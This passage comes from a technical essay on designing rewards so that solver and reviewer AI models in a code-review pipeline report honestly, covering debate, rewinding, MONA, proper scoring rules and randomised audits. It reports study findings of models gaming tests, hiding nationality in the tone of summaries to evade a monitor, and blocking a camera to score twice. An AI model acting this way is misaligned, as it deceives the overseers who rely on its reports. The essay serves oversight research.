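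Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows. He argued that two copies of one model with access to each other's reasoning might meet this condition, but that it fails if Alice is the stronger model. An operator who wants weak reviewers to check a strong solver would have this problem.

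### Rewinding a single prover

A prover with no opponent needs no beliefs about one. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, removes the opponent by using proofs with a single prover, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made this approach much more efficient in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Their verifier saves a snapshot of the prover, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another. The prover cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first.

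Suppose the solver's output is that most of 10,000 customers were charged correctly. Checking every charge directly would take 10,000 human judgements. Instead, the solver fixes its answer for every customer, and the verifier checks a random sample. The method requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements change. With ε = 5%, if the result is false, more than 5% of the solver's answers must be wrong, and 22 random checks have less than a one-in-three chance of missing all the wrong answers. The full protocol also verifies that the result follows from the answers, without redoing the calculation.

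Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the protocol lowers that third further. If the prover's reward is for convincing the verifier, honesty on a robust question is a dominant strategy, and lying does strictly worse. No other stage has to be capable or truthful for this to hold. (Rational proofs, which a later section covers, instead set the size of the payment so that honesty earns the most.)

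In a test with up to 67 million calls to a digit classifier, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. At the largest size, it took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, excluding a one-time preparation step.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, which a coding agent with access to files or the internet could easily do. The robustness condition is also a serious limit for code review. The question of whether the patch ever charges someone twice isn't robust, because changing a single judgement can change the answer, whereas the question of whether most customers paid the right amount is robust if 70% of them did.

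### Approving single steps

Another way to make a stage independent of later stages is to stop rewarding it for what they do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to one model that acts several times. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model then has no incentive to control any later state or reward, though it still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

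The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for each step. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, receiving a reward if they were correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same output, which made the code easy to write. Its recorded reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests. The model trained with MONA received less recorded reward but wrote better code.

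In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality.

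The remaining setting was a simple grid in which a camera ended the game after seeing one box go into a hole. Agents with long planning horizons learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a separate, frozen copy of the model and based the approval on that copy's decision. The hidden signals came back, even though the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate. The same could happen in a pipeline if an operator ran reviewer 2 on reviewer 1's report and rewarded reviewer 1 for the final decision. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) makes the general point that the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. The audit reward avoids this because the engineer checks the patch, not what later stages did with the report.

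MONA limits a model to learning strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder, and that MONA would have had trouble finding. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also does not stop a model from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

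### How much does honesty pay in practice?

Most experiments on debate have measured how often the judge is right, which can be misleading. A judge that believes everything a usually truthful model says will usually be right, but the model would be rewarded just as much for lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures the incentive to tell the truth. Its *agent score difference* is the logarithm of the judge's confidence in an agent that argues for the true answer, minus the logarithm of its confidence in one that argues for the false answer. The difference is zero for a judge that believes everything. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

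In a small trial on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other method tested. The advantage was larger with more persuasive debaters. The worst method was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single agent that may be arguing for either answer. It rewarded honesty less than letting the judge decide alone, apparently because the conversation gave the agent more chances to mislead. The agents lied only because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more effectively.

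A positive score shows that honesty is the better strategy against the opponent in the experiment, but not that it is dominant, meaning better against every opponent. In the example with 1,024 payments, honesty's advantage falls from 100 percentage points to 0.1 when Bob is guessing rather than capable. To look for a dominant incentive, an operator would have to repeat the measurement with weak, careless and cooperative opponents and take the lowest score.

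Two newer papers use debate to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when the judge is the weaker model, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The second paper leaves "fuzzy" tasks to future work. No program can score these tasks, and oversight would be most valuable on them.

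Debate was also the most successful of the four games to which Engels and colleagues applied the nested scheme from the first section. At a gap of 400 Elo points, its success rate was 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, and 9.4% for a wargame. The rates for all four games fall further when the system at the top is stronger. If the debate figure came from three equally difficult rounds, each would succeed about 80% of the time. Better incentives could raise that 80% only where a round fails because a model is dishonest, not where the overseer is unable to recognize the flaw.

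## When does a stage in a chain have a dominant strategy?

In a chain, reviewer 2 reads reviewer 1's report before writing its own, so it can respond differently to an honest report than to a dishonest one. This makes dominance harder to achieve than when reviewers work separately. In an earlier example, reviewer 1 received the audit reward plus 5 points whenever reviewer 2's report was correct. Reporting a real flaw is dominant if the two work separately. In a chain, however, an honest objection might confuse reviewer 2 into a wrong verdict, while reviewer 2 might find the flaw itself if reviewer 1 stays silent. Reporting then earns 1 point and silence earns −1 + 5 = 4, so reporting is no longer dominant.

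Ron proves the general result. If agents move one at a time and see every earlier move, a mechanism has dominant strategies exactly when those strategies are obviously dominant. An obviously dominant strategy is always dominant, so only the other direction needs an argument:

1. Suppose honesty is not obviously dominant for reviewer 1. Then some behaviour of the later stages makes honesty turn out badly, and some other behaviour makes a lie turn out better than that.
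2. The later stages can see which report reviewer 1 made. They could therefore follow a combined plan, with the bad behaviour after an honest report and the good behaviour after the lie.
3. Against this plan, reviewer 1 does better by lying, so honesty is not dominant.

Dominance has to hold even if the later stages' combined plan is against their own interests. A badly trained reviewer 2 might follow such a plan by accident.

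In a second-price auction, bidders can lose their dominant strategy when they bid in turn and in the open. With sealed bids, no rival can respond to a bid, so bidding one's true value is dominant, though not obviously dominant. If bidders instead announce their bids one after another, someone who values the object at $10 might face a rival who bids $11 after hearing $10 but only $3 after hearing $7. Bidding $7 then wins the object for $3, a gain of $7, while bidding $10 loses the auction and gains nothing. Only the last bidder still has a dominant strategy, because nobody can respond to that bid.

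Ron's mechanisms involve no chance, but the result also holds for random audits if each stage compares average points and the operator draws the audits publicly after the last report.

### How much later stages may affect a reward

The operator can use the equivalence to test each stage. Honesty is dominant only if its average reward under the worst response from later stages is at least as high as the average reward of any other report under the best response. A reward that meets this condition is *insulated*, meaning that later stages cannot change it enough to give a dishonest report a higher average reward than an honest one.

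Suppose the engineer audits every patch. Reviewer 1 earns 1 point if its report matches the audit, and a bonus of b points if reviewer 2 agrees with the report. Reviewer 1 is certain the flaw is real.

| Payoff to reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 agrees with it | Reviewer 2 disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 1 + b | 1 |
| Stay silent | b | 0 |

Reporting earns at least 1 and silence earns at most the bonus b, so honesty is dominant only if b is at most 1. If b is 1.5 and reviewer 2 says every patch is sound, silence is the better choice.

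The limit on the bonus b is lower when audits are rare or reviewer 1 is unsure. If the engineer audits a share α of patches and reviewer 1 thinks the flaw is real with probability q, reporting earns at least αq on average, and silence earns at most α(1 − q) + b. The bonus can therefore be at most α(2q − 1).

| Share of patches audited | Reviewer 1's confidence in the flaw | Largest safe bonus |
|---|---|---|
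| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.06 |

The operator can make up for rare audits by awarding more points for each one. But as reviewer 1's confidence approaches 50%, the limit on the bonus approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is safe at every level of confidence. Bonuses from several later stages can also add up. If the solver gets an agreement bonus from each of two reviewers, each bonus can be only half as large as a single one could be.

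No stage follows the last one, so its reward is always insulated, but this does not guarantee honesty. For example, if the last reviewer earns points only for agreeing with reviewer 1, its dominant strategy is to copy reviewer 1's report.

Later stages can also affect an earlier stage's reward when there is no bonus. Suppose reviewer 1 is 80% sure of a flaw and gains 10 points if an audit shows it was right or loses 10 if it was wrong, but reviewer 2 decides which patches the engineer audits. If reviewer 2 knows the truth and requests an audit exactly when the patch has no flaw, reporting a flaw loses reviewer 1 2 points on average, while silence gains 2. The operator therefore has to choose the audits by a random draw that no stage can influence.

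The audit should also cover the version of the patch that reviewer 1 read. Otherwise, if reviewer 1 reports the crash on an empty input and the solver fixes it, the engineer might find the patch sound and mark the correct report as wrong.

The test also has to include what happens after the pipeline finishes. Li notes that agents often lose their dominant strategies if one can later send another money or throw a brick through the other's window. Two reviewers that swap places on the next patch could do something similar by trading approvals.

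Even if reviewer 2's weights are frozen, the case for reporting a flaw still depends on a belief about reviewer 2. Suppose the frozen reviewer upholds 60% of sound objections. Under the approval reward, reporting a real flaw earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 points on average, and silence earns nothing. If the operator treats reviewer 2 as a chance event with known odds, reporting counts as dominant. But Li points out that any equilibrium strategy becomes dominant in this sense once chance moves with the same probabilities replace the other players. The belief about reviewer 2 is now written into the game as the 60% figure. Reporting still fails the stricter test of obvious dominance, because it could lose a point.

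### Hiding earlier reports

If reviewer 2 cannot see reviewer 1's report, it cannot follow the combined plan from Ron's proof. Zhang's pick-a-number game shows how much difference this can make. Each of two players chooses a whole number from 0 to K and receives that number plus λ times the other player's number. If K is 3, λ is 4 and both players choose at the same time, choosing 3 is dominant.

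If player 2 sees player 1's choice before choosing, player 2 can punish it. Suppose player 2 answers 3 with 0 and 0 with 3. Player 1 then earns 3 points by choosing 3, but 0 + 4 × 3 = 12 by choosing 0. Zhang proves that whenever λ is above K, no game with dominant strategies that produces the original outcomes can be obviously strategy-proof, even if it has many moves.

With smaller values of λ, the order of moves can be left open. Zhang describes a version for λ = 1 in which the players take turns raising their numbers by one step, and a player who stops cannot start again. At the start, a player who stops at 0 can earn at most 3 points, and only if the other player goes on to 3. A player who continues to 3 earns at least 3, even if the other player stops at once. Later, each player can withhold only the steps they have not yet taken, which limits how much they can punish the other.

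| How the players choose, for K = 3 | Values of λ for which choosing 3 is dominant |
|---|---|
| At the same time | Any positive value |
| In turn, with player 2 seeing player 1's number | At most 1/3 for player 1 |
| In alternating steps of one | At most 1 |

The limit of 1/3 arises because choosing 3 is sure to earn only 3 points, while choosing 2 could earn 2 + 3λ.

In the payments pipeline, reviewer 2 could submit a blind report before reading reviewer 1's. If the operator bases the 5-point team bonus on the blind report, reviewer 1 cannot affect the bonus, and honesty is again its dominant strategy. But the bonus then gives reviewer 1 no reason to help reviewer 2. The bonus could encourage reviewer 1 to write a clearer or more useful report only if reviewer 2 read it before reporting, and then reviewer 2 could also respond badly to honesty.

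With an agreement bonus, hiding reports does not change the limits in the tables above. If reviewer 2 independently calls a flawed patch sound, reviewer 1 still collects the bonus b by staying silent.

Secrecy also cannot create an *obviously* dominant strategy where no open mechanism could. Golowich and Li (2022) explain in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that any rule with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism also has one in which agents take turns making public announcements. A stage whose incentive depends on secrecy has to trust the operator to keep its report hidden, usually with no way to check.

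### Stages that care about the decision

So far, each stage has cared only about its reward. A reviewer might also want a particular decision, for example because its training has left it with a preference for rejecting patches. (A later section considers aims that the operator does not know about.)

Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that dominant strategies can achieve little when agents may rank the outcomes in any order. Suppose a rule uses the agents' rankings to choose among three or more outcomes, can choose any of them, and involves no chance. Stating one's true ranking is then a dominant strategy for every agent only if the rule is a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

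For example, suppose the solver and two reviewers vote to accept a patch, send it back for revision or reject it, and a three-way tie means acceptance. The solver votes to accept. Reviewer 1 prefers rejection to revision and revision to acceptance. Reviewer 1 should vote for rejection if reviewer 2 does, but for revision if reviewer 2 votes for revision, because voting for rejection would then create a tie and the patch would be accepted. By the theorem, no voting rule except dictatorship fixes this while all three outcomes remain possible. The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes, and a majority vote then gives each stage a dominant strategy if each simply prefers one of them.

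The problem is harder when a stage's preferences depend on what other stages know, which economists call *interdependent values*. Reviewers that all want a correct decision have such preferences, since each would change its mind about accepting the patch if it learned what the others had seen. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame studied such agents in 2006, assuming that each one's information has several dimensions. They required only an *ex post equilibrium*, in which honesty is best whatever the other agents know, provided that the others are honest. In general, the only deterministic rules that meet this requirement are constant, meaning that they choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

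Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 each know something about a patch's crash risk and its speed, and reviewer 1 cares more about crashes than reviewer 2 does. For reviewer 1 to report honestly, the decision must switch from "accept" to "reject" exactly where reviewer 1 is indifferent between the two, after any payments. The same must hold for reviewer 2. When reviewers weigh two kinds of information differently, payments generally cannot make them indifferent at the same points, so the decision cannot depend on their reports at all.

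Neither theorem restricts a stage that cares only about its reward, if that reward depends only on its own report and the audit. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem requires every ranking of the outcomes to be possible, but this stage is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the patch. The operator can therefore use its report in any decision rule without affecting its incentive. In the theorem of Jehiel and his co-authors, the decision has to change where a stage is indifferent, and this stage is indifferent everywhere. (Their result covers "generic" preferences, which exclude complete indifference.)

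But indifference alone gives the stage no reason to be honest. The audit gives it one by comparing the report with the patch, whereas the mechanisms in both theorems can use only the agents' reports. Tying the reward to the final decision makes the stage's values interdependent again. This happens even to a reviewer that cares only about points, if it earns a point whenever the pipeline decides correctly.

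The audit can also outweigh a small stake in the decision. Suppose reviewer 1 is certain that a patch is flawed but values its acceptance at s points. This stake works like a bonus that later stages control. An honest report earns 1 point on average in the worst case, where the operator rejects the patch, while silence earns −1 + s in the best case, where the operator accepts it. Honesty therefore stays dominant if s is at most 2. If the engineer audits one patch in a hundred instead of one in ten, with the same points for each audit, the limit falls to 0.2.

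### Honesty when the others are honest

Stages that do care about the decision can meet a standard weaker than dominance but stronger than ordinary equilibrium, which Li called *obvious ex post equilibrium*. Gkatzelis, Patel and colleagues (2021) define it in *Prior-Free Clock Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values*. Their definition compares worst and best cases, as in obvious dominance, but it assumes that the other agents act honestly and varies only what they might know.

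Suppose crashes and security holes are the only possible flaws in a patch. Reviewer 1 recognizes every crash, reviewer 2 recognizes every security hole, and neither raises false alarms. The operator rejects the patch if either objects, and each reviewer earns 1 point if the decision is right. If reviewer 1 finds a crash, objecting is certain to earn the point. If it finds none, approving is too, because an honest reviewer 2 will object to any security hole. No other report can earn more than 1 point, so honesty is an obvious ex post equilibrium, and reviewer 1 does not need to know how common security holes are.

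Reviewer 1 does need to believe that reviewer 2 is honest. If reviewer 2 approves patches with security holes, reviewer 1 might do better by objecting to a patch even when it has found nothing wrong with it. *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial auctions* (2002) makes the corresponding distinction for ordinary dominance: if every agent's honest strategy is dominant, honesty is an ex post equilibrium, but honesty can be an ex post equilibrium without being dominant for every agent.

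The example also depends on the reviewers being perfect. In the earlier case, three reviewers had to approve a patch unanimously, and each was right only 80% of the time. If the other two were honest, a reviewer that saw a flaw did better by approving the patch.

Gkatzelis and colleagues get honest information from bidders by taking away their stake in the outcome. In their auction, each bidder has a private signal that the quality of an object is high or low, and the object's value to each bidder depends on everyone's signals. The auctioneer picks a bidder at random, excludes them from winning and then uses their signal. An excluded bidder has nothing to gain from lying. The auctioneer may also learn from the signal that certain other bidders cannot have the highest value, and can then exclude those bidders and use their signals without risk of excluding the bidder who values the object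 most.

The random exclusions sometimes remove the bidder who values the object most. When everyone's signal matters equally, the auction still achieves at least a fifth of the best possible value on average. But with three groups of experts and five possible signals, Gkatzelis and colleagues' lower bound implies that no auction with honest reporting as an ex post equilibrium can guarantee more than a thirteenth of that value. Using audited reviewers with no stake in the decision avoids this loss, because the operator can learn what they know without excluding anyone.

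Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, drop the assumption that the other agents are honest. They require honesty to be each agent's best strategy whatever the others know and whatever they report, even when each agent's preference depends on the others' information. In a broad class of settings with payments, including auctions of a single good, they find that two conditions determine which rules can meet this requirement. "Higher" types must lead to "higher" outcomes, and the rule must treat certain "entangled" types identically. The second condition becomes more restrictive as the possible types become more closely spaced or as preferences depend more on others' information. So if reviewers have a stake in the decision, finer distinctions in what they know could mean that the operator can act on fewer of those distinctions.

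### Searching for an obvious mechanism

Operators may still want to ask stages about their preferences, for example when deciding which reviewer gets extra time with the engineer. Checking whether an OSP mechanism exists for a given rule can be hard, because the number of possible question sequences grows exponentially. Golowich and Li found a way to check without trying every sequence.

Suppose two reviewers compete for an hour of the engineer's help, which each values at 1, 2 or 3 points. The reviewer with the higher value should get the hour and pay the other's value, and reviewer 2 wins ties. Asking reviewer 1 for its exact value does not work. If its value is 3 and it reports 3, it may gain nothing, because reviewer 2's value may also be 3. If it reports 2, it may win for 1 point and gain 2, because reviewer 2's value may be 1.

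Asking "Is your value 1?" does work. If reviewer 1's value is 1, it cannot gain by saying no. If its value is higher, it gains nothing by saying yes and cannot lose by saying no and continuing honestly. Golowich and Li call such a question obvious, because every possible outcome of answering truthfully is at least as good as every possible outcome of lying. The operator can then run a clock auction by asking reviewer 2 the same question, moving on to "Is your value 2?" and so on.

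Suppose each agent has a finite number of possible types. A rule then has an OSP mechanism if and only if, whatever the agents' answers have ruled out, an obvious yes-or-no question remains until only one combination of types is possible. An obvious question stays obvious as the possibilities narrow, so a search for a mechanism can use any obvious question it finds and never has to backtrack. If a mechanism exists, the search constructs it.

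The search takes less than quadratic time in the size of a table listing every agent's payoff for every combination of types. Checking for ordinary dominant strategies takes linear time, so requiring obviousness adds relatively little computation. But the table itself can be too large. With four possible types per reviewer, it needs about a million rows for ten reviewers and about a trillion for twenty. Golowich and Li give a compact version of the table for rules under which an agent's payoff doesn't change when the other agents' types are swapped, and the search remains fast with it.

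If the operator describes the rule and the preferences by logic circuits instead, both problems become co-NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. When no OSP mechanism exists, there is still a short proof of this: a set of remaining possibilities for which no question is obvious. All these results assume private values, meaning each agent's preference depends only on its own information. They can help an operator divide up the engineer's time, but they don't cover reviewers whose preferred decision depends on what other reviewers have seen.

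## How can honest reporting be made each stage's dominant choice?

The impossibility theorems in the previous section don't apply to a stage that cares only about its own audited reward, so an operator can try to build the whole payments pipeline from such stages. The design below takes its scoring rule and the later refinement of its audits from published work, but the combination and the numbers are only an example.

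1. The solver submits a patch and states the probability that it is flawed.
2. Reviewer 1 reads the patch and states its own probability. Reviewer 2 then does the same, having seen both earlier numbers.
3. After all three have reported, the operator makes a public random draw to decide whether the engineer audits the patch.
4. If she does, each stage earns a score that depends only on its own number and her finding. Without an audit, no stage earns anything.

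### Scoring a probability against the audit

The score has to come from a proper scoring rule, which gives a stage its highest expected reward when it states the probability it believes. The oldest is the quadratic rule, which Brier introduced in 1950. A stage that states a probability q that the patch is flawed earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the patch is flawed and 1 − q² if it is sound. If reviewer 1 believes that the patch is flawed with probability 0.7, its expected score is highest when it states 0.7.

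| Reviewer 1 states | Score if flawed | Score if sound | Average score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

If a stage believes p and reports q, its average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. Reporting certainty when the belief is 0.7 therefore lowers the average score by 0.3², or 0.09.

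Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, contrasts the quadratic rule with a linear one that scores a reported probability q as q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Under the linear rule, a reviewer that believes the probability is 0.7 scores 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1. Without the squares, a reviewer does better by rounding its belief up to 1 or down to 0 than by reporting it honestly.

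No other stage's report enters the score, and no stage can influence the draw, so honesty is a dominant strategy at any positive audit rate. If the engineer audits one patch in twenty, every average in the table is divided by twenty and the ranking stays the same.

Strictly, the rule rewards the reviewer for predicting what the engineer will report. Suppose she detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound patches. A reviewer that believes a patch is flawed with probability 0.7 should then report 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, the probability that she will report a flaw. If she can never detect a certain kind of flaw, the reviewer's best report on a patch with only that flaw is that she will find the patch sound.

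The solver needs a second reward besides its score. With the score alone, it could write a patch that is certain to crash, state a flaw probability of 1 and earn a perfect score, while a solver that honestly reports a 30% chance of a flaw averages only 0.79. If the solver also earns 1 point whenever an audit finds its patch sound, an honest solver averages 2 − 2p + p², where p is the chance of a flaw. This average rises as p falls. The bonus doesn't depend on the probability the solver states, so honest reporting is still its best choice.

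Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that Agarwal and colleagues used, can undo all this. It generates several responses to the same input, compares their scores and, in its usual form, divides the differences by the spread of scores within the group. Suppose some of reviewer 1's responses to a patch state 0.7 and the others state 1. If the patch is flawed, stating 1 scores higher by 0.09. If it is sound, stating 0.7 scores higher by 0.51. The larger margin in the second case makes honesty the better choice on average, but dividing by the spread makes both cases count equally. Stating 1 scores higher 70% of the time, so training would push the reviewer towards false certainty. An operator that uses a proper scoring rule should leave out the division.

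### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

Honesty under the quadratic rule is dominant but not obviously dominant in Li's sense. If the condition of the patch counts as a chance event, then in an audited case an honest report of 0.7 can score as little as 0.51, while a claim of certainty can score 1. Obvious dominance fails in the same way at every belief except 0 and 1.

Another way to learn a reviewer's belief is to offer it a choice. Reviewer 1 chooses between a *bet*, which earns 1 point if the engineer finds a flaw, and a *lottery*, which earns 1 point with a known probability r. If it believes the engineer will find a flaw with probability 0.7, it should take the lottery when r is above 0.7 and the bet when r is below. *Explaining the BDM* traces this idea to Savage (1954) and credits Grether (1981) with proposing it and Karni (2009) with the formal analysis.

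*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2011) describes two versions of Karni's mechanism. In the *declarative* version, the reviewer states a number, and the operator then draws r at random between 0 and 1. The reviewer gets the bet if its number is at least r and the lottery otherwise. Suppose the reviewer believes 0.7 but states 0.9, and r is 0.8. It gets the bet, which it believes has a 70% chance of earning a point, instead of the lottery, which has an 80% chance. Overstating changes the result only in cases like this, where it lowers the reviewer's expected chance of a point, and the same holds for understating.

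The *clock* version shows the reviewer a number that rises from 0, while r stays hidden. The reviewer gets the lottery if it quits before the number reaches r, and the bet otherwise. The dominant strategy is to quit at 0.7.

*Obvious belief elicitation* (Tsakas, 2019) proves that this rising clock has no obviously dominant strategy. Suppose the number stands at 0.5 and a reviewer plans to stay until 0.7. If it stays, it may end up with the bet, which is worth 0.7 points to it. If it quits now, r may turn out to be 0.99, which makes the lottery worth 0.99. Staying would have won the same lottery, but the reviewer has to reason case by case to see this.

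Tsakas also introduced a descending mechanism that always has obviously dominant strategies. A simple falling clock shows why the direction matters. The number starts at 1 and falls towards the hidden r. The reviewer can stop the clock at any point before it reaches r and take the bet. Otherwise, the reviewer gets the lottery, with an r chance of winning.

| Number on the clock | Follow the plan to stop at 0.7 | Deviate |
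|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The bet (0.7) or a lottery worth more | Stop now and get the bet (0.7) |
| 0.7 | Stop now and get the bet (0.7) | The bet (0.7) or a lottery worth less |

In both rows, the worst result of following the plan is as good as the best result of deviating. The good lotteries come first on a falling clock, so a reviewer that stops early can no longer get one.

This argument depends on the reviewer treating the bet as a single prize worth 0.7. If the reviewer instead considers winning and losing separately, the bet's worst result is zero points and the comparison fails again. Treating the bet as a single prize would also make the comparison work for the quadratic rule, as it did for the audit reward earlier. The falling clock makes the comparison easier, because at each moment the reviewer only has to check whether the displayed number is above its belief, instead of averaging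 two scores for every possible report.

The choice also works for agents that dislike risk. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse reviewer shades its report towards 0.5, where it scores 0.75 whatever the outcome. Healy's version is a list of 100 rows, each offering the bet or a lottery, with the lottery's chance of winning ranging from 1% to 100%. The operator picks one row at random and pays out what the reviewer chose there. A lie can only leave the reviewer with the worse option on some rows, so honesty is the best choice whatever its attitude to risk. But the incentive is weaker for the same prize. With a belief of 0.7 and r spread evenly between 0 and 1, an honest report has an average chance of winning of 0.745 and a claim of certainty 0.70, so exaggeration reduces the expected result by half as much as under the quadratic rule.

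A falling clock also gives the operator less information. If r is 0.85 and the reviewer has not stopped the clock by then, the operator learns only that the reviewer's belief is below 0.85. This would happen 90% of the time for a reviewer that gives a patch a 10% chance of a flaw, and most patches in a working pipeline presumably get similarly low estimates. Hao and Houser note that the incentives survive any continuous distribution that covers the whole range, so the operator could draw r mostly from low numbers. The reviewer's choices at high numbers would then rarely count.

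People may do better with a clock even when it rises, which is the wrong direction. Hao and Houser gave 130 participants a bag in which two or three of ten chips were white, so that everyone knew the right probability, and asked for it through the declarative version or the rising clock. Answers were more accurate with the clock, partly because it more often ended before a careless participant had answered, but also because participants played the dominant strategy more often.

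Scores, clocks and lists all need what Hao and Houser call the *no-stakes condition*, under which the agent's other wealth doesn't depend on the event. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains why every mechanism needs an assumption of this kind. If reviewer 1 believes the patch is flawed with probability 0.7, but values a point twice as much when it is flawed, it acts as if the odds of a flaw were 2 × 0.7 to 0.3 and reports 0.82. A reviewer that believes the probability is 0.82 and values a point equally whether or not the patch is flawed would make the same choices in any mechanism, so no mechanism can reveal both beliefs correctly.

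An operator could create this problem by accident, for example by giving flawed patches double weight in training. The solver's bonus for sound work is also a stake. This is harmless if the solver maximizes average points, but a risk-averse solver would overstate the chance of a flaw to hedge against losing the bonus.

### Auditing suspicious work more often

Auditing every patch at the same rate wastes the engineer's time, because she mostly reads patches that nobody doubts. Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that concentrates audits on suspicious work:

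1. The solver submits an answer or abstains. An abstention gets its own score and no audit.
2. The reviewer flags the answer as wrong or leaves it unflagged.
3. Every flagged answer gets an audit. Each unflagged answer also gets one with probability ρ, by a draw that takes place after the answer and the flag are final and that neither stage can see.

The random part of the auditing, called *random review*, gives every submitted answer at least a probability ρ of an audit, and both stages can lose points if a miss is discovered. Without random review, a reviewer that never flagged anything would never have a miss on its record, and the operator could not distinguish it from a reviewer whose solver makes no mistakes. The operator should record an unaudited answer as unknown, never as correct.

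Because the reports now affect which patches are audited, a proper scoring rule no longer ensures that honest reporting is optimal. Suppose any report above 0.5 counts as a flag and guarantees an audit, unflagged patches are audited at a rate ρ of 5%, and reviewer 1 believes a patch is flawed with probability 0.3. An honest report scores 0.79 on average when audited, but its expected score is only about 0.04 because audits are rare. A report of 0.51 is always audited and scores 0.75 on average. Reviewer 1 therefore does better by flagging a patch it thinks is probably sound.

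Dividing each score by the probability of the audit that produced it removes the distortion. The score from auditing an unflagged patch is then multiplied by 20, and the two averages return to 0.79 and 0.75.

The division also relaxes the previous section's rule that no stage may influence which patches get an audit. Suppose reviewer 1 is 80% sure of a flaw, and gains 10 points if an audit proves its report right or loses 10 if the audit proves it wrong. Reviewer 2 can guarantee an audit by flagging a patch, but does so only when it knows the patch is sound. If unflagged patches have a 10% chance of an audit, reporting the flaw earns reviewer 1 an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points. If the stakes fall to 1 point when an audit is certain, reporting the flaw earns 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points, the same as if every patch had a 10% chance of an audit. Reviewer 2 can still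 change how often reviewer 1 gets a reward, but not reviewer 1's average reward.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same division, known as inverse-probability weighting, to estimate how well the whole pipeline is doing. Suppose reviewer 1 flags 100 of 1,000 patches and audits confirm that 80 are flawed. Random review then covers 45 of the 900 unflagged patches and finds 2 flawed patches that the reviewer missed. Of the 145 audited patches, 82 (57%) were flawed, but most of that sample had been flagged. Each of the 2 misses stands for 20 unflagged patches, so the estimate is 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 flawed patches, or 12%. This estimate is rough, because one miss more or less would have moved it by two percentage points. It also relies on the engineer's judgment, so it omits flaws that she cannot recognize.

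Random review does not by itself make the solver honest. In the game from the second section, the solver gained an extra 0.5 points from an unsound answer and lost 2 points if it failed a check. If the reviewer never flags anything and ρ is 5%, the expected penalty is only 0.1 points. Even with perfectly accurate audits, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 points to deter the solver whatever the reviewer does.

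If audits are inaccurate, there may be no penalty large enough to make sound work the solver's dominant choice. Suppose the engineer's audits detect 90% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of sound patches, and a bad reviewer flags half of all sound patches and no flawed ones. A flawed patch is audited with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, while a sound one is audited with probability 0.525 and fails with probability 0.525 × 0.1 = 5.25%. A larger penalty therefore makes sound work less attractive, a reversal that Agarwal and colleagues warn of. Dividing the solver's penalties by the audit probability would prevent it, because the average penalty would be 90% of the basic penalty for a flawed patch and 10% for a sound one, whatever the reviewer flagged.

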